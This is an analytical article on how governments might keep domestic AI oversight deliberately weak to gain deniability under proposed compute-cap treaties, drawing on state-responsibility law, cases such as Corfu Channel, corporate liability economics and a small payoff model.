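# Deliberately weak domestic AI oversight as a route to state deniability

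## What does it mean for a state to keep its AI oversight weak on purpose?

Strategic underinvestment means keeping oversight weaker than the state could afford, in order to avoid knowing or being shown to know what domestic firms are doing. This can give the government deniability, which is the ability to reject responsibility for an act because nobody can show that it knew of the act or took part in it. For example, researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit how large an AI system anyone may train. These agreements would bind states, but private firms carry out most large training runs. A government could therefore give its AI regulator little money and few powers, share in the gains when a domestic firm breaks the limit, and answer any complaint by saying that it did not know.

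The proposed limits mostly concern compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Developers train large models on specialised processors called AI chips and measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the size of a run, usually stated in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. The cap is low by current standards, since 50 to 100 existing models had already passed it by mid-2025, by Scher and colleagues' count.

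Suppose a treaty with that cap is in force, and a firm in one member country spends thirty days training a model on 4,000 H100-equivalents in a leased building (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip). Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100-equivalents, under realistic but fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, reach 10^24 FLOP in 11.7 days. At that rate, the firm's run uses about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap. An engineer leaves the firm and tells a foreign intelligence service, which checks the story against chip sales and satellite pictures of the site. The foreign government then takes the evidence to the other parties. The host government replies that it did not know about the run. It had no means of knowing, because its law does not oblige firms to report training runs, and its AI office has six staff and no right to enter a data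 centre.

Assume that every word of the reply is true.

The foreign government in this story is acting as the international verifier, the party that checks compliance with the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) allows either a government or an outside body to fill that role. (The paper also uses "compute cap" for a limit on how many chips an actor may own, which is a different rule from the one the firm broke.) *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods a verifier could use. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, while others need its permission or depend on special rules for the hardware. These methods detect unauthorised training runs or data centres, but detecting one, for example by satellite, does not show what the host government knew about it.

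### Two ways to hold the state responsible

A legal complaint against the host usually starts from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, which this United Nations body of legal experts adopted in 2001. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission counts as the state's own and breaches one of its international obligations. The complaining government can therefore argue its case in two ways.

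It can try attribution, the legal step of treating someone's conduct as the state's own act, and argue that the training run was the host state's act. Attribution works if the firm is an organ of the state, if it was using governmental powers given to it by law, if it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state afterwards "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own. Otherwise the firm's conduct is not attributed to the state. The International Law Commission explained this partly as a way of respecting the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

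In the hypothetical case, the firm's conduct can't be attributed to the host state because the firm acted alone. The rule on adoption might still make the host responsible if it seized the finished model and announced it as a state achievement. The host would have a much better defence if its ministries had bought access to the model like any other customer.

The other argument concerns due diligence, a state's duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm by those under its jurisdiction. This argument rests on the government's own failure to act, so nobody has to show that the firm was its agent. In the International Law Commission's example, a state is not responsible, as such, for private individuals who seize an embassy on its territory, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The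 Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about greenhouse gases in 2025, when it read the Paris Agreement as requiring due diligence in domestic climate measures, including measures on the activities of private actors.

A state accused of failing in due diligence can answer that it did not know, and that it could not reasonably be expected to stop what it could not see. International courts have ruled on how much weight this excuse carries in general, but a treaty can also settle the question in its own text, so its wording matters a lot.

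In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to conduct training runs above the cap and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The host state would certainly argue that a government cannot permit a run it has never heard of, though that reading is open to dispute. A second clause gives the host less room to plead ignorance. It requires each party to report every run above 10^22 FLOP before the run begins, including runs by private firms, and on its face it makes no exception for runs the government was unaware of. But a further clause requires a party that "discovers" a run above the thresholds to report and halt it, so a government that discovers nothing has no obligation under that clause.

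### Four governments with the same answer

The host's reply would sound the same coming from four quite different governments.

A state may fail to monitor AI firms through incapacity or neglect. In a case of incapacity, the state has a data centre on its soil because electricity there is cheap, but it has no engineers who could interpret a training log and no money to hire any. In a case of neglect, the state could afford an inspectorate but never set one up. The bill stalled, the ministry had other priorities, and nobody decided that AI firms should go unmonitored.

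A government practises strategic underinvestment when its officials consider an AI inspectorate, have a fair idea of what it would find, and deliberately leave it unbuilt or understaffed. The closest idea in criminal law is wilful blindness, which means suspecting a wrong and avoiding the inquiry that would confirm it. The comparison is imperfect because a government can choose to keep its oversight weak years before there is any particular training run to suspect.

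The last government knows all about the run and lies. This is concealment.

A government that keeps its oversight weak can truthfully say it did not know what a firm was doing. In at least one respect, this makes strategic underinvestment harder for a verifier to deal with than concealment. A government that lies about what it knew leaves evidence of that knowledge, such as a briefing note, a message from the firm, or an official who was present and later defects. If the government did not know, no such evidence exists. An investigator could at most hope to find traces of the earlier decision to keep oversight weak, such as a budget cut soon after a warning or a refused offer of technical help.

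Of the other conditions, incapacity is probably the easiest to distinguish from strategic underinvestment, because outsiders can see roughly what a state can afford. A government that inspects its banks and chemical plants competently will struggle to claim that it can't carry out inspections. Neglect is much harder to distinguish, because a negligent government and a calculating one may have the same oversight budget and number of staff, and differ only in their reasons.

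A state's motive for weak oversight is hard to determine even when no treaty is involved. Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have backed away from more ambitious rules on large-scale AI because neither side wants to fall behind the other. That reason is openly stated and has nothing to do with deniability, so weak oversight by itself is poor evidence of a plan. Motives can also mix inside one government. For example, the finance ministry might want to save money and the industry ministry might prefer to leave firms alone, while one security official notices that weak oversight will give the state deniability later. It is not obvious whether that government's oversight should count as deliberately weak.

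The argument about deniability concerns strategic underinvestment, in which a state keeps its oversight weak on purpose. Secretly directing a firm is a different problem, and the rules on attribution already cover it, at least on paper. Weak oversight caused by poverty or disorganisation still matters, because any treaty rule strict enough to catch a calculating government will also apply to governments that are poor or disorganised, and because a lying government will use whatever excuse works for honest ones.

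### Where AI treaty researchers raise the problem

Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly dealt with opponents other than states that keep their oversight weak on purpose. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that governments play a major role in AI development and that attempts to defeat verification come from well-resourced states. Those assumptions suit their purpose of asking how the United States and China might check on each other. But a government that merely leaves its firms alone has no project to hide, and it falls outside their main focus.

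Baker and colleagues come closer when they ask, in a table of broader challenges for verification, how anyone could determine whether a firm's violation of international rules is "government-backed". They suggest imposing reporting duties, because a host government can be expected to detect a violation on its own territory sooner than an international verifier would, and to report it. If the government fails to report the violation, it could be complicit.

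There is some basis for expecting the host state to notice concealed AI activity before foreign inspectors do. Scher and colleagues point out that a state can compel chip owners to declare their chips, check distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and send in the police if it suspects concealment. Foreign inspectors can do little of this without the host's cooperation.

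But all of this depends on the host having set up some means of looking, and strategic underinvestment consists in not doing so. The host in the invented case had no way to detect the run, so it did not find it before the foreigners did. Its silence is equally consistent with complicity, incapacity and neglect. Baker and colleagues rightly state the inference cautiously ("could indicate"). In an appendix, they also list what a verifier might do with ambiguous evidence in general. It could ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of computing clusters. It could also impose part of a penalty, so that nobody can assemble a large violation out of several doubtful ones. The verifier can take these steps without settling what the government knew, but the other parties must act before they are sure, which is a lot to ask when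 the accused is powerful.

The other relevant passage is in Scher and colleagues' commentary on their draft. The draft would have each state locate its larger clusters of AI chips, register them and move them into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that this may not give enough assurance if a country could "purposefully undermine its own domestic centralization efforts". This is very nearly the worry about deliberately weak oversight, but the surrounding paragraph is only about a state running a secret AI project on undeclared chips. As extra safeguards, they point to intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, in which other parties demand access to a suspicious site.

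According to an appendix to the same draft, other countries must be confident that the domestic authorities have not "accidentally overlooked" any clusters and, more critically, that the state has not deliberately concealed any. If officials design a search to miss clusters, the failure is neither accidental nor quite concealment, and the draft has no separate category for it.

The omission could become more serious as violations get smaller. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of where enforcement of AI agreements would break down, detecting hidden computing capacity is the first task to become intractable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably still fairly easy to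 find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The firm in the invented case, with its 4,000 chips, is in the doubtful range. If the threefold yearly fall continued, a firm could train an equally capable model after three or four years on roughly 50 to 150 such chips, which would fit in a few racks. By then the host government could be the only party with a realistic chance of noticing, which would make its claim not to have noticed harder to test.

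No treaty capping AI training is in force. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the one they propose does not yet exist, and *How to Catch a GPU*, from July 2026, still treats such agreements as proposals. So nobody can have observed a government using weak oversight to get around a compute cap. The argument that some government would do so is an inference from what it would stand to gain and from how governments have behaved under other treaties and towards other industries. A country with a small AI office today is not evading a cap, because there is none yet for its firms to break.

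## Why would a government gain by not looking?

A government gains from ignorance when monitoring would expose it to more blame than it would prevent. Legal scholars worked out this incentive for companies in the 1990s. In the United States, a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employees ignored company policy or express orders. Under this rule, called strict vicarious liability, the company is responsible for someone else's wrong whether or not it was itself at fault. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that the rule may discourage a company from watching its staff closely. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compared liability rules that might correct the problem.

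According to Arlen and Kraakman, monitoring employees lowers a company's expected penalty in one way and raises it in another. It deters some employees, so the company has fewer crimes to be penalized for (the deterrent effect). But it also makes the authorities more likely to discover the remaining crimes, because they can demand the company's records and because employees who find something may report it (the liability enhancement effect). For example, a brokerage that tapes its brokers' phone calls will deter some fraud, but prosecutors can use the recordings against it.

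In their worked example, five employees of an unmonitored company each commit a crime, and the authorities have a 1/5 chance of detecting each one, so the company expects to pay one fine, F. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring. The company therefore does better without monitoring, and raising the fine widens the gap. The example assumes that the company gains nothing from the crimes. If it profits from them, monitoring also costs it the profit on the two crimes prevented.

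A company can also pretend to monitor. If employees believe the pretence, only three offend. Real monitoring would still cost the company 1.5F plus expenses, while pretending leaves the chance of detection at 1/5 and costs 0.6F. The company therefore does best by announcing a programme and not running it, but employees who understand this won't believe the announcement.

Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on whether the company monitored. Suppose the company owes nothing if it monitored properly, and otherwise pays a fine of twice the cost of monitoring for each wrong the authorities detect. In the same example, not monitoring now costs twice as much as monitoring, so the company monitors. They prefer a mixed rule, under which a company that did its duty still pays a reduced penalty and so still has a reason to prevent crimes by other means. Under either rule, a court must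 be able to define proper monitoring and check whether it took place, although they think even a badly specified duty would produce some monitoring.

### Carrying the argument over to states

In *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law*, Posner and Sykes (2006) compare a state to an employer and its officials and citizens to employees. They conclude that a state should be responsible for what individuals do when it can monitor them at reasonable cost and when penalties on the individuals themselves would not deter them enough. They also repeat Arlen's caveat that an employer's monitoring may create records that opponents can use in court. An article on cyberspace by ORF, an Indian think tank, describes the same problem for governments. A state has to monitor its networks to prevent misuse, but more monitoring increases its risk of liability for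 harm it fails to prevent.

Governments differ from companies in several ways, some of which strengthen the incentive not to look and others of which weaken it. Prosecutors can force a company to hand over its files, but no international court can search a ministry, so evidence of what a government knew has to come from leaks, defectors, foreign intelligence or whatever the government chooses to release. That makes monitoring less dangerous for a state than for a company. A government that is confident of keeping secrets might prefer to watch its AI firms closely and lie about it.

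On the other hand, a state can gain more from ignorance than a company can. The company in the example pays the same fine whether or not its managers knew, but a state accused of failing in due diligence can hope that pleading ignorance will also reduce the penalty. In principle, due diligence is a duty-based rule of the kind that Arlen and Kraakman recommend, and a state that monitored properly would have nothing to fear from it. But their remedy works only if the duty is definite and somebody can check that the state carried it out. A general duty to make reasonable efforts, which foreign governments judge after the event, falls far short of both conditions.

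States also have no shareholders. Posner and Sykes point out that voters can remove a government only at elections and care about many things besides international law, and that nobody can take over a badly run state as an investor might take over a badly run company. They still expect democratic governments to respond to penalties. Compensation comes out of budgets that politicians would rather spend at home, industries hurt by trade sanctions complain, and officials need a record of keeping promises if they want to negotiate other agreements. They are less hopeful that penalties would influence an authoritarian leader who answers to nobody.

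The size of the penalty is hard to predict too. Posner and Sykes find only a loose relation between the harm a state does and the sanction it suffers. The injured state often retaliates, and the ORF article notes that such countermeasures can include acts that would otherwise be unlawful, with almost no limit on their scope. So a government deciding whether to look has to guess how other countries would respond with and without proof that it knew.

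### A small model of the choice

The model below is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented and its units are arbitrary.

A government has joined a treaty with a compute cap. There is a chance v that a domestic firm attempts a training run above the cap, and a completed run is worth B to the state. Monitoring AI firms costs the state c. Other countries detect a completed violation with chance d. Once they have detected it, q is the chance that they can show that the government knew. The sanction is S1 if they can show this and S0 if they can't. The government has three options:

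- Not looking pays v × (B − d × (q × S1 + (1 − q) × S0)).
- Looking and tolerating the run pays the same with a higher q, minus c.
- Looking and stopping the run pays −c.

Suppose that v = 0.5, B = 10, c = 1, d = 0.4, S1 = 40 and S0 = 5. Let q be 0.8 for a government that looked and 0.1 for one that did not. The second value is above zero because outsiders might infer knowledge from traces of the decision not to look. The right-hand column of the table changes only d, to 1.

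| Choice | Payoff if outsiders detect 40% of violations | Payoff if outsiders detect every violation |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | 3.3 | 0.75 |
| Looking and stopping the run | −1 | −1 |
| Looking and tolerating the run | −2.6 | −12.5 |

A government that did not look faces an average sanction of 8.5 (a tenth of 40 plus nine tenths of 5) if other countries catch a violation. They catch only 40% of violations, so the state expects to lose 3.4 on a run worth 10, which leaves 6.6. A firm attempts a run only half the time, so the payoff is 3.3. A government that looked and did nothing faces an average sanction of 33, or an expected loss of 13.2, which is more than the run is worth.

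Saving money on inspectors explains very little of the gain. If monitoring were free, the payoff from stopping the run would be 0, and the payoff from not looking would still be 3.3. The government gains because not looking lowers q, making it harder for outsiders to prove that it knew. If not looking left q unchanged, its payoff would be −1.6, and the government would do better to monitor its firms and stop the run.

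Increasing the penalty for proven knowledge has little effect. With these numbers, outsiders both detect a violation and prove knowledge in only one case out of 25, so S1 would have to rise from 40 to about 255 before stopping the run became the better choice. A large enough sanction would work here, unlike in the case of the company that no fine could persuade to monitor, but other countries may be unwilling or unable to impose one of that size.

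Better outside detection is a more obvious remedy, but even if foreigners catch every violation, not looking has a payoff of 0.75 and is still the best choice. Perfect detection strongly discourages a government from knowingly tolerating a run, because the result would be ruinous, but it has much less effect on a government that has arranged not to know. Detection also has plenty of room to improve, since Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research before anyone could use them.

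Better detection alone would be enough to make some states stop the run. When outsiders detect 40% of violations, a government does better by not looking than by stopping if B is above 1.4, but when they detect all violations, B has to exceed 6.5. Better detection also makes proof of knowledge more effective. The government prefers to stop once q for a blind state passes 0.2 if detection is perfect, compared with 0.71 if detection is 40%. Minimum oversight standards, compute registries and a presumption of knowledge would each work by changing one or more of these values.

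*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga and colleagues, 2020) reaches a related result about a defender who can't be sure who attacked. In its model, some improvements in detection weaken deterrence, including detecting more attacks whose perpetrator is hard to identify. The defender is unsure who acted, whereas the uncertainty here is about what a government knew, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But it suggests that treaty designers should ask which violations a new detection method would reveal, and whether anyone could act on them.

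### What the model leaves out

Inspectors in the model catch every run, but real inspectors would miss some, and the liability enhancement effect would then hurt honest governments too. Suppose that inspectors miss one run in five, and that their files make the government's knowledge as easy to show as if it had tolerated the run. The payoff from looking in good faith then falls slightly, from −1 to about −1.3.

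The model also keeps v fixed, although firms would probably attempt more violations under a government they knew was not looking. If v rose to 0.9, not looking would yield 5.9. The model also treats the state as one person who collects the gains and suffers the sanctions. In practice, a minister who benefited from a booming AI industry may have left office by the time any sanctions arrive. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge a similar problem in large public companies, where managers bear much of the burden of policing but do not directly bear the company's liability.

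Some governments will fail to look because AI firms don't want inspectors, a reason unrelated to sanctions. Arlen (2022), in *Countering Capture*, argues that large corporations can use their influence over Congress and the White House to reduce enforcement, especially where they face only civil penalties. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects AI companies to gain political power and lobby against limits on AI development, as they already do against regulation. A government that gives in to them ends up with the same weak AI office as one that wanted deniability, and gets deniability as a side effect.

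Officials may also not calculate this way. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the relevant evidence includes experiments on people who choose to stay ignorant.

### What blindness costs the state

In the model, inspectors are useful only for stopping a run. Its most serious omission is that a government has other reasons to want to know what its AI firms are doing, which strengthens the case for looking.

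A government that ignores a training run in the hope of an advantage might be unable to control the resulting model. Barnett warns that, without visibility into AI development, a firm could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials even knew it existed. The release would be very hard to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which is easy to copy, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted.

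A government that avoids looking also loses information about security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes AI institutions modelled partly on nuclear ones, lists the main things regulators could require from firms: notice before each frontier training run, details of physical security and cybersecurity, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs, and safety test results. Without such reports, a government may not notice that a rival is stealing its firms' models or renting their chips. It would probably lose some tax information as well, since records of who owns expensive chips and rents them out also show taxable property and income.

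The same paper describes the burden on industry as low, because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. That supports a small value for c. The cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is well below the frontier and would cover more firms, so monitoring compliance would cost more.

The model can represent these benefits as a single number, the value of seeing. In the base case, a government that put this value above 4.3 would prefer looking and stopping the run to not looking. This threshold is less than half the value of the run itself, so an ordinary concern for security might be enough to make a government look.

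But a government can also look in secret. Suppose it hides its records so well that outsiders would have only a 0.3 chance of showing that it knew about the run. Looking and tolerating the run is then worth 0.9 before counting the value of the information, which is better than the −1 from stopping it. If the information is worth more than 2.4, secret monitoring also beats not looking. This government would then have a reason to watch its firms but no reason to restrain them. If that is right, deliberate blindness should appeal most to governments that can't keep secrets, such as those with an active press, independent courts and officials who leak. A government that can keep secrets would more likely monitor its firms and hide what it learns.

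A government that doesn't look can also lose the trust of its partners. Barnett argues that states will probably accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same, and that even a state that honestly tracks its own chips has to let others verify this. A government that doesn't know what its firms are doing can't offer much assurance about them. Its partners might respond to a violation by dropping their own limits, whether or not they can prove that it knew, so this loss belongs in S0. In the base case, S0 would have to rise from 5 to about 29 before stopping the run became the better choice. The collapse of the treaty could easily be that bad for a government that joined because it feared an AI race, though one that joined reluctantly might not mind much.

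### Which governments have most to gain

The gain from a violation, B, is likely to be largest in a country with leading AI firms, armed forces that could use their models and a rival to stay ahead of. The United States and China, which Barnett calls the primary actors in AI development, both fit this description. Most AI chips are in American data centres. Barnett also notes that economic and military pressure from abroad may push a state towards more advanced AI even if it is confident in its domestic regulation. Powerful states are also harder to punish, which lowers both S1 and S0. The countries whose compliance matters most to a compute cap may therefore have the strongest incentive not to look.

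A country that merely hosts a foreign firm's data centre gets some jobs, rent and tax, but most of the benefit goes to the firm and perhaps to the firm's home country. If B is 2 for such a host, its payoff is −0.7 from not looking and −1 from stopping the run. The host expects to lose from the violation, but it doesn't monitor because it would lose more by doing so. This is closer to neglect than to strategy. If somebody else paid for the inspectors, the host would do better to let them in, but a government with a B of 10 would still choose not to look.

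B can also be negative, because officials who believe that a run might produce a catastrophically dangerous model have to count the danger to their own population. With B at −10, not looking yields −6.7, and the government should certainly monitor its firms. The whole argument is therefore open to the objection that governments would presumably join a compute treaty because they feared large training runs. Barnett reasonably expects leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development to be worried enough to enforce the rules.

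The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that a government sees every violation as dangerous. A government might fear an unrestricted race and still welcome one extra training run at home, especially if everyone else kept to the cap. In the earlier example of the firm with 4,000 chips, other firms had already trained models at that scale without catastrophe, so officials could easily regard the run as profitable and fairly safe. A later government might also inherit the treaty without sharing the fears of the one that signed it.

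Officials can also misjudge B. Barnett suggests that the incentive to develop a dangerous model may be especially strong when the model can automate AI research, because its dangers may be less apparent than those of a system that could do immediate harm. In that case, the government would act because B looked large and positive, and discover only later that it was negative.

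## Does not knowing excuse a state under international law?

Not knowing is at best a partial excuse. A state isn't responsible for every unlawful act on its territory, but it can't settle the matter by saying it knew nothing, and under some rules it is responsible if it should have known. Lawyers call what a state should have known constructive knowledge, as opposed to actual knowledge. A government that keeps its AI oversight weak can truthfully deny actual knowledge. Its legal exposure depends on whether constructive knowledge is enough and, if so, on what a state without inspectors should have known.

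The leading case is about sea mines.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between Corfu and the mainland. They kept to a channel in Albanian waters that the Royal Navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked in early 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine, and the *Volage* hit another while towing her. At least 44 men died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel. Albania's lawyers eventually accepted that the mines had been laid recently.

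Britain and Albania agreed to put the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which decides legal cases between states. The court ruled in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Britain had formally accused Albania of laying the mines itself, but offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy beyond a few launches and motor boats. Britain's more serious accusation was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. It relied on Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, who testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships at the port of Sibenik a few days before the explosions.

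The Court sent two naval experts to Sibenik to check Kovacic's story. It concluded that what he had seen himself did not prove that those ships had mined the strait, and that the rest of his evidence was second-hand. A charge this serious against a state required more certainty. The Court never found out who laid the mines.

Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, the Court agreed and held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Albania's lawyers had conceded that it would be responsible if it had known in time to warn the ships. Albanian lookouts reported the British squadron at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the *Saumarez* hit a mine, and nobody sent a warning. The Court held that every state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to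 be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. Lawyers have cited that phrase ever since, and a government that has arranged not to know will point to the word "knowingly".

The International Court of Justice has held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that control often keeps a foreign victim from getting direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. This widens the kinds of evidence a victim may use more than it lowers the standard of proof, because the inferences must still "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

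The Court also said that other states may ask the territorial state for an explanation, and that it cannot simply reply that it did not know. Up to a point, it may have to describe how it used "the means of information and inquiry at its disposal". For the government in the earlier example, with a six-person AI office and no right to enter a data centre, that description would be short. The Court's phrase seems to cover the means a state has, and would be hard to extend to means it chose not to have.

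### A state that watched too closely

The Court inferred Albania's knowledge partly from how closely Albania guarded the strait. In May 1946 an Albanian coastal battery fired towards two British cruisers, and the government then demanded that foreign ships ask permission to pass. An officer who stood in for the coastal commander shortly before the explosions testified that lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel. Because the mines were laid during this period of close watch, the Court considered Albania's plea of ignorance improbable from the start.

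This is an awkward way to prove a case, because Albania could have removed this part of the evidence against itself by posting no lookouts and sending no diplomatic notes. For example, the Court's experts reported that guards with binoculars at three places on the coast must have noticed the minelaying. Nobody proved that there was a post at one of the three, Denta Point, so the Court disregarded it and relied on the two posts that Albania had itself declared. The Court did not ask whether Albania should have had a post at Denta Point.

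Some of the other evidence would still have been available if Albania had posted no lookouts. The channel runs close to the shore under good vantage points, the nearest mine was about 500 metres from the coast, and the experts calculated that the minelayers would have spent between two and two and a half hours in the area. In January 1949 the experts tested a blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night, and observers at St George's Monastery, one of the lookout posts, saw and heard it. But this evidence shows only what a guard would have noticed if one had been there. Without the posts, the Court would have had to hold that Albania ought to have kept a watch, which is a different and more ambitious finding.

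The Court also considered Albania's behaviour after the explosions, which was separate evidence from the lookouts. In two telegrams to the United Nations, the government protested against the British ships that had come to sweep the channel. It did not protest against the mines, although anyone who mined its waters without permission would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It also did not warn shipping about the minefield or open an inquiry, while Greece appointed a commission at once. The Court thought this suggested that the government knew about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

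That is good evidence, but it probably would not have been enough on its own, and a government that had planned its ignorance could easily avoid creating such evidence. When foreigners produced proof of an illegal training run, it would express outrage, order an investigation and perhaps fine the firm. Its surprise might even be genuine. So a less watchful Albania would have been considerably harder to hold responsible, though it might still have lost.

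Five judges thought the evidence was too weak. Krylov (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, objected that the visibility test took place on a calm, clear night, with observers who knew exactly when the boat had set out. They saw it at 670 to 800 metres, but the mine nearest to the monastery was 2,000 metres away. A watch that works in normal weather can fail in rain, and in his view the case remained one of "possibilities and probabilities". His criticism of the test is fair, but it matters less because the majority also found that the minelayers must have come within about 500 metres of the coast on part of their course.

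The more important part of the dissent for weak AI oversight is about fault. Krylov argued that Albania could not be responsible on the ground that it ought to have seen the minelayers. He found nothing negligent in its coastal watch, given a small country's limited resources, and he doubted that international law obliged a coastal state to prevent secret minelaying at all. He also objected that the majority relied on Albania's special vigilance while some of the judges relied on its lack of vigilance, which he considered contradictory.

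A state that watched closely must have known, and a state that did not watch failed in its duty to be vigilant. These two grounds contradict each other as a description of one country in one month, but they fit together rather well as general rules, because a government could not escape both. The judgment, however, rests only on the first. Judge Alvarez wrote separately that states have a duty to have known of harmful acts wherever they have local authorities, but the majority did not go that far. Whether there is a general duty to keep watch is still disputed, even though the law on vigilance goes back at least to the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872.

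A foreign government complaining about an AI training run would need evidence comparable to the lookouts. It might show that customs officers had cleared the chips or that a state-owned utility had connected the building to the grid. Few governments could remove all such traces, because they need customs and electricity for other reasons. But it would still be hard to prove from these facts that the state knew about the run. An official who approves a large power connection knows that there is a data centre, but not how many operations the firm will use on a single model.

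### From "must have known" to "should have known"

The majority in the Corfu case concluded that Albania did know, but later lawyers have often treated the judgment as an early example of constructive knowledge. Moynihan (2016) observes in *Aiding and Assisting*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that once a court infers knowledge from circumstances, it becomes hard to separate what a state knew from what it must have known and what it ought to have known.

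The International Court of Justice (2007) explicitly stated a should-have-known test in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia over the Bosnian war. The charges included complicity in the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995 and failure to prevent it. Complicity required that Serbian state organs knew genocide was about to happen or under way. That charge failed because Bosnia had not shown that anyone told Belgrade of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. But a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide if it "was aware, or should normally have been aware" of a serious danger of genocide and did not use the means it had to prevent it, and the Court found that Serbia had breached this duty.

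The test is wider than Corfu in two ways. The less obvious one, which may matter more for AI, is that a state need only know about a serious danger of the act, not about the act itself. A government practising strategic underinvestment may know nothing about the particular firm or run, but it does know about the danger. Its deniability would be much weaker under a treaty with this test, because its accusers would need to show only that officials understood the risk. An internal paper on whether to fund the inspectorate might show this.

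The state also can't defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed. The Court held this irrelevant because several states acting together might have succeeded.

The case offers limited guidance for two reasons. First, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, had raised his concerns with President Milošević in person, and the Court found that the Serbian authorities "could hardly have been unaware" of the risk. It therefore never had to decide what a government should have known without such warnings. Second, the word "normally" is ambiguous. It could refer to what this particular government would have learned through the channels it had, or to what a properly run government would have learned. A state with a tiny AI office would naturally argue for the first reading.

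The International Court of Justice also declined to lay down a general rule. It said that the duty to prevent varies with each treaty's wording and the acts to be prevented, and it confined its ruling to the Genocide Convention. To be sure of having a should-have-known test, drafters of a compute treaty would therefore have to write one into the text. Timing would also be a problem, because under the Court's approach a state breaches a duty to prevent something only once it happens. If a compute treaty imposed only that duty, a government could leave its AI firms unsupervised for years and not breach the treaty until one of them exceeded the cap.

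### What governments say about cyber operations

The closest existing parallel is cyber operations in which private hackers use computers in one country to attack another, and the host government says it did not know. Many governments have published their views on this situation, so the available sources go beyond judges' opinions in unusual cases.

The best-known attempt to state the law is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017, which is not binding. A group of international lawyers wrote it, sponsored by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre accredited by NATO. They agreed that states have a duty of due diligence over cyber operations from their territory, and that a state can breach it through constructive knowledge, meaning that it should have known of an operation even if it did not. But they did not think the duty required general prevention, a limit that CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an online guide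 to the debate, also adopts. They therefore saw no obligation to monitor networks. Some governments thought even this duty too demanding. *The due diligence doctrine under Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that one of the Manual's editors acknowledged that certain states had "pushed back".

It is slightly odd that a state is responsible for what it should have known, yet has no duty to look. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, tries to make sense of this by asking what a state must do to be in a position to know. He argues that it must use the sources of information it already has and set up at least the basic laws and administration through which it can learn of harmful activity. It could, for instance, require firms to report serious incidents. Every state can pass such a law, whatever its technical capacity. But Kreuzer treats reporting laws as good practice rather than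 a legal obligation, because states do not yet adopt them consistently enough.

He also lists circumstances that might show that a state ought to have known of an operation, including a sharp rise in bandwidth, unusually large data transfers, the use of government infrastructure and routine state investigations that should have caught it. The last is the same kind of evidence as the Albanian lookout. If routine investigation counts as evidence of constructive knowledge, a state that investigates nothing leaves its accusers less evidence, and even a jump in bandwidth proves little unless somebody was measuring it.

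The positions that CCDCOE has collected differ on both the duty and the knowledge it requires.

| State or group | Is there a binding duty for cyber operations? | Is it enough that the state should have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Yes | Yes, if others can establish this "to an appropriate level" |
| Austria | Yes | Yes |
| Norway | Yes | Yes |
| African Union | Yes | Yes, taking account of the state's capacity and money |
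| Canada | Still studying the question | Unclear, but it would probably not expect a state with limited technical capabilities to respond to an operation it failed to detect |
| New Zealand | Not yet convinced | No, any duty should require actual knowledge |
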